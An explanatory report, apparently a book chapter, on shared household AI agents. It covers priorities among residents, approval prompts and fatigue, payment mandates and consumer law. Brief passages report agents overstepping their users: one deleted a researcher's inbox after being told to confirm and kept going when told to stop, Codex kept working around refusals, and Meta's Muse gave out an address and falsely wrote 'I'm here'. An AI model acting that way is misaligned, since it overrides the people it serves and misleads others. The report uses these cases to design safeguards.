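*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly train models on conversations with a single user. When several people share an agent, the software typically combines their messages into one user's turn and labels each with a name. The model then has to work out from the text who wants what and whose request takes priority.

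In the researchers' formal description, each person $i$ has a level of authority, private information, and a function $U_i$ that takes both into account and measures how good an action is for them. From the actions that an explicit policy allows, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest weighted total,

$$w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \cdots + w_N U_N(a).$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight given to person $i$. With equal weights, measuring each person's dissatisfaction by the squared gap sets the thermostat to the average, 20.3, while measuring it by the gap itself sets it to the median, 21. Someone has to choose the measure and the weights, because the formula doesn't determine either.

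The researchers tested 26 models on three kinds of office task, with the priorities and permissions fixed in advance. In one, people of different rank gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to choose which ones to accept and then carry those out. In another, it had to give protected information to authorised people and refuse everyone else, including impostors. In the third, it had to find a meeting time that suited everyone who had to attend. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models.

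| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right instructions (F1) | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
| Carrying them out | 93.1 | 89.3 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Keeping information from unauthorised people | 91.1 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Giving it to authorised people | 84.1 | 60.4 | 73.9 | 92.9 |
| Arranging meetings | 69.4 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 80.1 |

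Nearly all the models were less accurate when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 for carrying out instructions when requests were compatible and 86.8 when they weren't. Some models may also have their own assumptions about who is in charge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points when the person with the most junior job title had the most authority, although the prompt stated that titles didn't matter. The other three models in that test were unaffected. A household agent with the same tendency might obey a parent about the lights in a teenager's bedroom, even if the family had left that decision to the teenager.

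Privacy tended to weaken over longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to give authorised people the information they had asked for. In a home, such an agent might keep a lodger's appointments private from other residents but also withhold them from the lodger.

Much of the difficulty in scheduling meetings came from keeping track of who wanted what. When the researchers replaced the participants with a single organiser with access to everyone's calendars, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points. In one of the original conversations, Llama 3 70B, an older model, said everyone had agreed to meet on Wednesday at 10.30 after one participant had said they couldn't make that time. A household agent that made this mistake could tell the family that everyone had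 agreed to 21 degrees when the lodger had not.

These tests used simulated people and only office settings. Newer models may do better, and family members rarely use false credentials to control a thermostat. The failures to keep track of people are probably the most relevant to a home, because they also occurred when everyone was honest.

### Enforcing priorities outside the model

A separate program can look up who outranks whom, so the model doesn't have to track it. In Yang and colleagues' simplest version, software removed lower-ranked people's requests before the model received them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, which was within the margin of error. Removing a request can also remove context the model needs.

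Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, used a more elaborate design with four stages:

1. Ordinary software looks up each person's rank and permissions.
2. A model plans how to respond to each person. If a lower-ranked request is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, the plan can include it.
3. A separate model call answers each person without access to the others' conversations.
4. Ordinary software checks every answer. It blocks protected information, and it sends answers that break an instruction back for revision.

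The researchers compared this with the standard setup on two of the office tasks.

| Model | Authorised requests served, before and after | Accuracy when instructions conflict, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.7% → 98.9% | 87% → 97% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 71.5% → 99.2% | 85% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% → 99.1% | 58% → 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 25.7% → 58.9% | 31% → 78% |

The weakest model gained the most in accuracy, which is promising for households that run a small model on their own hardware. The improvement in serving authorised people also matters, because a system can easily protect privacy by refusing everyone.

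All four models also got a perfect privacy score, but this was almost inevitable because the test counted an answer as a leak only if it contained a protected string, and the final check blocked exactly those answers. Before that check, scores ranged from 93.2% to 99.8%. Household secrets are rarely fixed strings; for example, an agent could reveal the lodger's medical treatment just by saying that Thursdays are difficult.

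The accuracy scores have a similar weakness, because the same programs that sent answers back for revision also scored them. Revision added between 3 and 6.5 points when instructions conflicted. This was more than half of Qwen's gain but only a small part of Gemini's and GPT's, so separating the conversations and planning explicitly probably helped those two a lot.

A household could divide the work in the same way. The agent would turn "I'm boiling in here" into a temperature and confirm it with the speaker. The platform would store one preferred temperature per resident, calculate the median in ordinary code and set the thermostat to it. The agent then couldn't favour the most insistent person, but the household would still have to decide whose preferences the platform counts.

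### When the agent should hand the question back

An agent can apply a method that the residents have agreed on, such as setting the heating to the median of their requests, but it shouldn't invent one for them. Suppose the account holder says, "Ignore the lodger's heating requests from now on." Calculating a new median won't settle this, because the account holder is trying to change who has a say. The agent should keep using the existing method and explain that removing someone's say is a decision for the residents. The platform has to enforce this, since a model may comply if someone keeps insisting. In a coercive home, refusing the request can still provoke the person who made it.

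The agent should also decline to settle a disagreement when a wrong decision would mainly harm one person or be hard to reverse. If the second adult wants the living-room camera on during a party and the lodger wants it off, a majority of residents can't consent on the lodger's behalf. The agent also has reason to consult the household again when one resident keeps losing. If the lodger has been three degrees too warm for two weeks, the agent could point this out and suggest taking turns.

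When the agent returns a decision to the residents involved, it should give them all the same short account, such as "There are different requests for the heating tonight. It will stay at 20 until you agree." It shouldn't pass on anyone's private reasons or argue for one side. If residents dispute what they agreed last week, it can show them the recorded setting, but it shouldn't judge who is being unreasonable.

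Delegating loses its purpose if the agent refers too many questions back to residents. In the Kratos+ survey, 72% of participants wanted negotiation with as little interaction as possible. The agent can automatically settle ordinary disagreements about heating, such as a half-degree difference, and leave residents to decide who has a say.

When an agent leaves a disagreement to the residents, the device's current setting favors whoever prefers it. If a thermostat stays at the 22°C the account holder wants, the account holder has little reason to compromise with a lodger who wants a different temperature. The lodger may also depend on the account holder for a room, and could get a fairer temperature from a formula than from a conversation. Both problems are smaller if the residents agree when the lodger moves in on how to settle disagreements and which setting to use in the meantime.

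## Deciding which actions need approval

Even when residents agree on whose wishes count, they have to decide what the agent may do without approval. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, a request for a person's permission before the agent takes an action. Each prompt takes some attention, and people who get too many stop reading them, so a household has to choose which actions need one.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

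Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) worked out the general idea for LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that read email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated how likely it was that the person wanted a meeting added, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, meaning that the person doesn't want it. Let $b$ be the benefit of a right action and $L$ the loss from a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting without asking is better than doing nothing if

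$$(1-p)\,b > p\,L, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad 1-p > \frac{L}{L+b}.$$

An agent controlling a lamp only has to be right more than half the time, because a mistake does about as much harm as a success does good. Suppose instead that the agent can unlock the front door for a courier, where a successful delivery is worth \$20 and letting in a burglar costs \$5,000. It would then have to be right more than $5000/5020$, or 99.6%, of the time, so an agent that is right 99.5% of the time should not unlock the door without approval.

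Asking helps only if the person may notice the mistake. Let $q$ be the chance that they do, and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is better than acting at once if

$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

This is the earlier test for clarifying questions, with the gain from asking written out. The figures below are illustrative and use $c$ = \$0.10.

| Action | $p$ | $L$ | $q$ | $pqL$ | Better than acting at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
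| Unlock the front door | 0.005 | \$5,000 | 0.8 | \$20.00 | Yes |
| Buy a returnable item | 0.05 | \$8 | 0.8 | \$0.32 | Yes |
| Buy a returnable item, after many prompts | 0.05 | \$8 | 0.2 | \$0.08 | No |

The \$8 is the postage and trouble of returning the item, not its price. The purchase is ten times as likely to be wrong as the unlocking, but a prompt about the purchase saves far less. The purchase prompt stops being worthwhile once approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many prompts, cuts $q$ to 0.2.

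At that level of attention, a prompt about the door still passes the test, because it saves \$5. But the test compares asking only with acting at once, and the agent can also leave the door locked. Compared with that, asking is worth

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,(1-q)\,L - c,$$

which is \$14.80 for an attentive person and minus \$0.20 for a tired one. If residents approve prompts without reading them, the agent shouldn't offer to unlock the door at all.

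Prompts about small matters can also make prompts about large ones less effective. If a stream of purchase prompts lowers $q$ from 0.8 to 0.2, the next prompt about the door saves \$15 less. At full attention, each purchase prompt has a net gain of 22 cents, so it takes 69 of them to make up for that loss.

### Sorting the actions in the example home

Households can usually judge whether an action is reversible, how much harm a mistake would cause and who would suffer it, but few will estimate probabilities for every action.

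| Action | Can the household reverse it? | Loss if it is wrong | Who bears the loss | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heating up two degrees | Yes | Small | Everyone at home | None |
| Close the water valve after a leak alarm | Yes | Small, while waiting could flood the house | Everyone at home | None, but the agent tells the residents |
| Buy a returnable item | Mostly | Postage and time | Both adults | Only above an agreed amount |
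| Pay someone new | Often not | The whole payment | Both adults | Either adult, each time |
| Email the account holder's employer | No | Possibly a job | Account holder | Account holder, each time |
| Turn on the living-room camera | It can't make someone unsee the video | Privacy | Whoever is in the room | The people in the room |
| Unlock the front door for a visitor | Relocking it doesn't remove an intruder | Large | Everyone who lives there | A resident, each time |

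$c$ has to include the harm caused by delay. If a pipe bursts while the account holder is in an hour-long meeting, and the agent waits for approval to close the water valve, the home floods for an hour.

It matters who receives an approval prompt. If a platform sends every prompt to the account holder, that person alone can approve a use of a household camera that harms a lodger or a cleaner.

The table applies to actions that the agent chose itself. When a resident with full hands tells the agent to unlock the door, they have already made the decision, so a prompt is useful mainly for confirming who spoke. Prompts are more useful for steps that nobody mentioned, such as opening the gate as part of arranging a plumber's visit.

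### How attention declines

Phones had this problem first. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), a field study, found that whether people want an app to have access depends on the context. Both findings appear in a review of earlier research by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

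Together these findings suggest that a single answer given at installation is a poor basis for later access, since few people read the request and their preferences may change with the situation. Phones now mostly show the request when an app first needs access to something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that this suits an app that uses a handful of resources, but an agent may need several pieces of information for one task from the user.

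Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they work with and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of frequent prompts, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents were describing their own behavior, so they probably read requests less carefully than they reported.

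Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of prompts. Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to constant clicking. However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of them.

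Tests with commands known to be dangerous are better evidence. According to the blog Hyrax, which reports Anthropic's results, testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At $q = 0.05$, prompting before unlocking the front door would save \$1.25 compared with unlocking it at once, and prompting before the purchase would save two cents.

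Those rates probably understate how well residents would do. Unfamiliar syntax can make a computer command's effect hard to see, whereas most people understand "unlock the front door". The decline over a session is more relevant to a home, although prompts there are usually spread over the day. An agent that asks for approval for each of its 40 daily actions would pass 50 prompts on the second day.

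### What a useful prompt says

Suppose the account holder asks the agent to send an insurer only the total cost of some repairs. The agent copies rows from a bank statement into a spreadsheet, adds them up, and asks, "Send repairs.xlsx to the insurer?" The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the bank records that the account holder wanted to keep private.

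*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests in which earlier steps determine whether the next one is acceptable. The study assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
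| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quoted the user's restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated the combined effect in one place, with links to the steps behind it. For the repairs, it might read: "You asked to share only the total. Sending this file will also show the insurer 14 payments from your bank statement." The account holder can see the problem without opening a log.

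Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The extra benefit of organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Participants also met unsafe requests far more often than residents would, which probably kept them alert.

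A better prompt raises $q$ but takes longer to read. If time is worth \$20 an hour, reading the last prompt costs about 18 cents and reading the short one about 9 cents. Going by the study's catch rates, the longer prompt raises the expected saving for the front door from \$11.25 to \$18.95, which is well worth the extra 9 cents of reading time. For the returnable purchase, it raises the expected saving from 18 cents to 30, which barely covers the extra time.

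People also refused more legitimate requests when they had more to read. If $r$ is the chance that someone refuses a right action, asking is better than acting only if

$$p\,q\,L > c + (1-p)\,r\,b.$$

If a delivery is worth \$20, wrong refusals cost about \$1.66 per prompt with the short description and \$2.82 with the fullest one. The fullest description is still better overall for the door, but its extra refusals would probably cancel its small advantage for the purchase.

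Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the person can undo the action, and how. In a shared home, showing who asked for the action and whom it affects would also help. The platform should take these facts from its own records, since an agent misled by a malicious email might describe the action wrongly. The approval should cover only what the person saw. If the payee or amount changes afterwards, the platform has to get approval again.

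### Approval per action, per task and by standing rule

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people without software backgrounds supervise an agent. The 113 participants followed the same simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a \$25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

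Participants in one group had to approve every action. In another group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
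|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set standing rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which delayed the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they usually approved the action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the day's tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for these actions. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

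The study can't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed the worst requests. The difference from the automatic-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some unrequested actions were also welcome, since most participants in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. But the result is a good reason not to treat "ask" as the safe middle option.

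Approval per task avoids some of the repetition. The agent shows a plan, and the person approves it as a whole. Suppose a task has six steps, each with an expected loss of five cents from a wrong action. At $q = 0.8$, a prompt about one step saves four cents, less than its ten-cent cost, while a single prompt about the whole plan saves

$$0.8 \times 6 \times \$0.05 = \$0.24.$$

Reviewing a plan catches mistakes only if they are visible in the plan. Claude Code users seem to examine plans more closely than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts. They may have rejected some of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they found a mistake.

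A plan can't cover details the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the time of a visit in a plumber's email. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the end result, because an early mistake can ruin all the steps that follow. For the plumber's visit, the household could approve the plan at the start and receive another prompt just before the agent opens the gate.

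Standing rules suit narrow, recurring jobs, such as the monthly electricity payment. Yan's four categories were too broad for standing rules, since "allow spending" would cover both a necessary airport ride and a lounge pass. More specific rules take longer to write, but the agent could propose one after the household has made several similar decisions. It should ask for confirmation before adopting the rule, because someone who has clicked "allow" ten times may have been in a hurry.

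### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could try to predict the user's answer instead of asking. Wu and colleagues showed 205 people scenarios in which an assistant wanted to share their data with tools for travel, shopping, health, finance and other purposes. Participants could allow or refuse the sharing, either once or always. In some scenarios, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

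Almost all participants (97.0%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and 91.1% at least once withheld data that the task needed. Nobody gave the appropriate answer every time. When participants mistakenly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time.

The researchers then built a predictor that combined OpenAI's o3-mini language model with a method that finds people who have made similar choices. It matched 85.1% of participants' decisions. Its highest-confidence predictions matched 94.4%, but they covered only 25.9% of requests. A household that automated only those requests would still have to decide about three-quarters of requests itself.

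| Out of 100 requests | Automate everything | Automate only confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests left for a person | 0 | 74 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | About 15 | 1 or 2 |

Of the 15 errors with full automation, about ten would withhold something the person was willing to share, and five would share something they wanted to keep private. If the agent wrongly withholds information, a grocery order might fail and someone would have to step in. But if it gives a delivery company the lodger's medical details, that can't be undone.

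The predictor was less accurate in some of the areas that matter most for a household agent, at 80.1% for smart-home requests and 59.1% for payment details. Most of its errors on payment details were overcautious, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that participants would have allowed. It also needs a history of each person's choices. Without one, it was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than the 69.3% it would have scored by always approving. A history of one to four queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

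These figures cover only the clearest cases, because the researchers scored the predictor on "always" and "never" answers and left out people who wanted to decide again next time. A prediction also counted as accurate if it matched the person's choice, even when that person chose to share too much. A predictor that learned from a tired resident's approvals could therefore reproduce the effects of approval fatigue. The study was about sharing data, so it provides little evidence about whether software could predict when to unlock a door.

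### What commercial agents offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's Codex. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between constant prompts and automatic review by a language model, with little information about how the model decided and little control over it.

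ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, they couldn't set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking for approval, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Codex clearly labelled its automatic review, but users could only switch it off for all tools at once. A household might want automatic review for the lights but not for the bank account.

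The proposed systems did better in theory, but none of the 21 provided all three properties the researchers looked for: little effort from users, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that gives the same result each time. Several provided two. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and only one accounted for malicious users in a shared system. Commercial agents did better at letting people revise their choices. These products change quickly, so some gaps may have closed since June.

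Automatic review can still be useful. In the tests Hyrax describes, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did not get worse over a session. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result, and the tests used computer commands rather than household actions. But if a reviewer caught 89% of wrong requests to unlock the door, the expected loss from unlocking it without a prompt would fall from \$25 to \$2.75.

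Asking residents for approval could still be worthwhile after the automatic review. If they caught 13.6% of the remaining mistakes, a prompt would save another 37 cents and cost ten. This assumes that people do as well on the cases the reviewer misses as on the rest, which is doubtful when a clever email that fooled the reviewer could also fool the resident. In Yan's study, the automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved almost half.

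As with other limits, the platform has to enforce the requirement to ask for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going after she told it to stop.

### Refused and unanswered prompts

An agent that is refused permission may look for another way to reach the same goal. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. In a home, an agent refused permission to unlock the front door for a plumber might open the garage instead. An approval prompt should therefore let the person refuse either the specific action or the whole goal, and a refusal to let the plumber in should apply to every door.

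An approval request may go unanswered, particularly at night. The household should decide in advance what the agent will do in that case, based on whether waiting or acting could do more harm. For example, the agent could keep the door locked and hold a payment until morning, but close the water valve without approval to stop a leak.

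## Limits on spending and on messages sent in someone's name

If an agent sets the heating too high, someone at home can turn it down. If it makes a mistake in a purchase or message, someone outside the household may act on it before anyone notices. A shop may have packed the order, or a buyer who was sent the household's address may be on the way to collect an item. Whether the household can cancel the order then depends on the shop's policy or the law, and it can't take back the address. Purchases and messages therefore need limits that apply before the agent acts, and purchases also need a record of what the person authorised.

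### From an instruction to a payment

Online payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with signed records called mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

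Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent hasn't put together yet, while a closed one covers a specific basket. A person who is present can approve the closed mandates directly. If the account holder wants the agent to shop while they are at work, the purchase goes like this:

1. The account holder tells the agent what to buy. The agent turns this into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
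2. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software and not a language model, displays the limits. The account holder approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They work only with this agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't copy and use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed statement of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. Each contains a hash of the shop's statement, a short code that would change if anyone altered the statement.
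5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandates and takes the payment. It sends back a signed receipt, and so does its payment processor.
7. If there is a dispute, the parties can compare the mandates with the receipts.

The shop and the card company enforce the limits in ordinary code. A prompt injection might make the agent try to pay a shop that the account holder didn't name, but the payment would fail.

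AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how to verify that the records match, but not how to use them to settle a dispute or how long companies must keep them. It also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. If a retailer supplies the agent, runs the shop and processes the payment, all the evidence in a customer's dispute with that retailer comes from the retailer itself.

### A grocery mandate for the example home

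Suppose both adults want the agent to do the food shopping under four limits: groceries only, at most \$120 a week, only from two named shops, and no subscriptions. The limit on shops is easy to set because AP2's checkout mandate has a setting for allowed merchants and its payment mandate has one for allowed payees.

To enforce the weekly limit, the payment mandate can cap each payment at \$120 and allow one payment a week. AP2 also offers a budget, but it covers the whole life of the mandate and doesn't reset. With only a \$480 budget for four weeks, the agent could spend everything on the first Monday. The documentation defines the cap on each payment in cents, so \$120 is 12000, but its example of a budget appears to be in dollars. Someone who entered 12000 for both could set a budget of \$12,000.

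AP2 has no setting for groceries as a category. The household can instead list acceptable products by the shop's product codes, with a quantity for each. The basket must match the list exactly. If the list has one loaf and two cartons of milk, a basket with only the milk fails, and so does one with an added bar of chocolate. The list can include alternatives, such as three kinds of loaf. AP2 doesn't support spreading one list over several orders, so the household would probably approve a new list every week.

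| What the agent tries to buy | Shops and amount only | With a weekly product list |
|---|---|---|
| \$95 of food | Allowed | Allowed if every item matches |
| The same food, but the shop has no bread | Allowed | Blocked unless the list includes an alternative |
| A \$100 gift card from a named shop | Allowed | Blocked |
| A \$10 delivery membership that renews monthly | Allowed | Blocked |
| A second order in the same week | Blocked | Needs another approval |

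AP2 has no built-in ban on subscriptions either. A product list blocks a membership that the shop sells as a separate item. But AP2 describes each product only by a code and a title, so if the shop uses the same code and title for a single bag of coffee and a monthly subscription, the mandate can't distinguish between them. The weekly frequency doesn't help, because it only limits how often the agent may pay. A token that works for only one order may stop the shop from taking a second payment, but the household could still owe the money.

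Developers can add new limits to AP2 if they define how to check them. A proper weekly limit would allow a payment of $a$ dollars at time $t$, measured in days, only if

$$a + \sum_{t-7 < t_i < t} a_i \le 120,$$

where $a_i$ is an earlier payment and $t_i$ is when the agent made it. If the agent spent \$70 on Tuesday and \$45 on Thursday, a \$12 order on Saturday would bring the total to \$127, so the software would block it. A limit that resets every Monday is simpler, but it lets the agent spend \$240 in two days by shopping on Sunday and again on Monday. In both versions, the company that issues the payment tokens has to keep the total, since each shop sees only its own orders.

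With AP2's current settings, the weekly list suits this home best. The agent can start from last week's list and highlight the changes, so the adults have less to read. If an item is out of stock, the shop can refuse the order and ask the account holder to approve the new basket.

### What a signature can't prove

A signature proves only that someone approved particular limits at a particular time. That is narrower than the "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" promised in AP2's documentation, where "non-repudiable" means that the user can't later deny it.

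Suppose the account holder asks for cereal without nuts because a guest has an allergy. The agent puts the wrong cereal on a list of 35 products, and the account holder approves the list with a fingerprint. Every check passes, and the record shows that the account holder approved that cereal but doesn't include the words "without nuts". AP2 relies on the agent to work out what the user wants, so a misunderstanding still gets a valid signature. The approval screen should therefore quote the original request, which helped people catch unsafe actions in the study of prompts by Hossain and colleagues. The platform should also keep the request with the mandate.

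In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and then signs with its own key rather than the user's, so the signature proves only that the company recorded consent. A mandate for the shared card also does not show that the second adult agreed to it.

Mandates still help when someone breaks the limits, because the records show if the agent ordered from a third shop or paid \$150. But the shop can also use the checkout mandate as evidence against a customer who complains. A household that signs a vague mandate may find it harder to object to what the agent bought.

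### Other payment schemes

Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* classes OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) as a checkout protocol and AP2 as an authorisation protocol. In the version of ACP released in 2025, the shop receives a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The token limits the loss from one purchase but doesn't record a broader instruction such as "groceries only".

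Card networks add their own controls. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which combines registered agents, payment tokens and consumer-set controls. Visa's Intelligent Commerce lets approved agents buy within spending limits. A network can apply a spending limit at any shop that takes the card, but it usually processes a total rather than a list of products, so it can't easily distinguish bread from a gift card.

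### Agents in bank accounts

A household bypasses all these schemes if it gives the agent its online-banking password. Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported in October that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given these agents permission and their login details, but most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. Some banks also saw agents contact call centres or appear to act without a customer's instructions. The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no number of accounts, so it is weak evidence of how common any of this is.

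Mills reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Morgan Stanley denied having observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That denial is compatible with the rest of Mills's account, because an agent that a customer has given access isn't necessarily rogue. The banks often can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did.

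Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already give it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access could warn the adults about an unusually large card bill but couldn't pay it. However, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warns in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) that an agent can take in a card's whole transaction history within seconds. Customers can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

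Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to open a separate account with a limited balance for the agent's payments. If the account has no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than it contains, whichever payment protocol it uses. Each week, the adults should add only enough to bring the balance back to \$120. If they instead add \$120 every week and the agent spends \$80 a week, the account will hold \$160 after four weeks and \$280 after the next deposit.

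### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Consumer law mostly deals with thieves and bad sellers. An agent that misunderstands its user is neither.

In the United States, federal rules let people challenge unauthorised credit-card charges and certain billing errors. But if a customer authorised an agent to shop and it misunderstood, the customer may have to pay, according to banks cited in KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Kiplinger compares using an agent to handing someone a credit card, where the bank treats whatever they buy as authorised. Kiplinger's main expert, Aaron Painter, runs Nametag, which sells identity checks, so he has an interest in warning people about weak verification, but his account of the banks' position matches KSL's. According to Kiplinger, American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by agents in November 2026.

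In the UK, Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* recommends paying by credit card because Section 75 makes the card company share the seller's responsibility if the seller misdescribes the goods or breaks the contract. Section 75 covers items costing between £100 and £30,000, so it wouldn't cover most groceries. It also wouldn't cover a correctly described sofa that the agent ordered in the wrong colour.

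The right to cancel is more useful for the sofa. Shoppers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason or proving that anyone was at fault. They may have to pay for the return, and the right doesn't cover fresh food or made-to-order goods. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has published research on agents and consumers, and guidance on following consumer law when using agents, according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*.

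Australian law also concentrates on the product. *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (Leigh, 2026), an assistant minister's statement from 21 November, says buyers may be entitled to a repair, replacement or refund if a product is faulty, unsafe or doesn't match its description. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces these rules. If an agent orders size 9 shoes for someone who takes size 8, and the shop sends good shoes in size 9, none of those conditions applies, so the buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

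In all these countries, the household is therefore least protected when the agent buys a product that isn't defective but that nobody wanted. The household should check that a shop accepts returns before letting an agent buy there without approval. The agent should ask before each purchase that can't be returned.

### The agent that gave out an address

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. It can fill out forms and negotiate for its users, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Later that month, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace.

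Sataua reports that Meta's Muse agreed to sell Robb's keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer arrived late at night. Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

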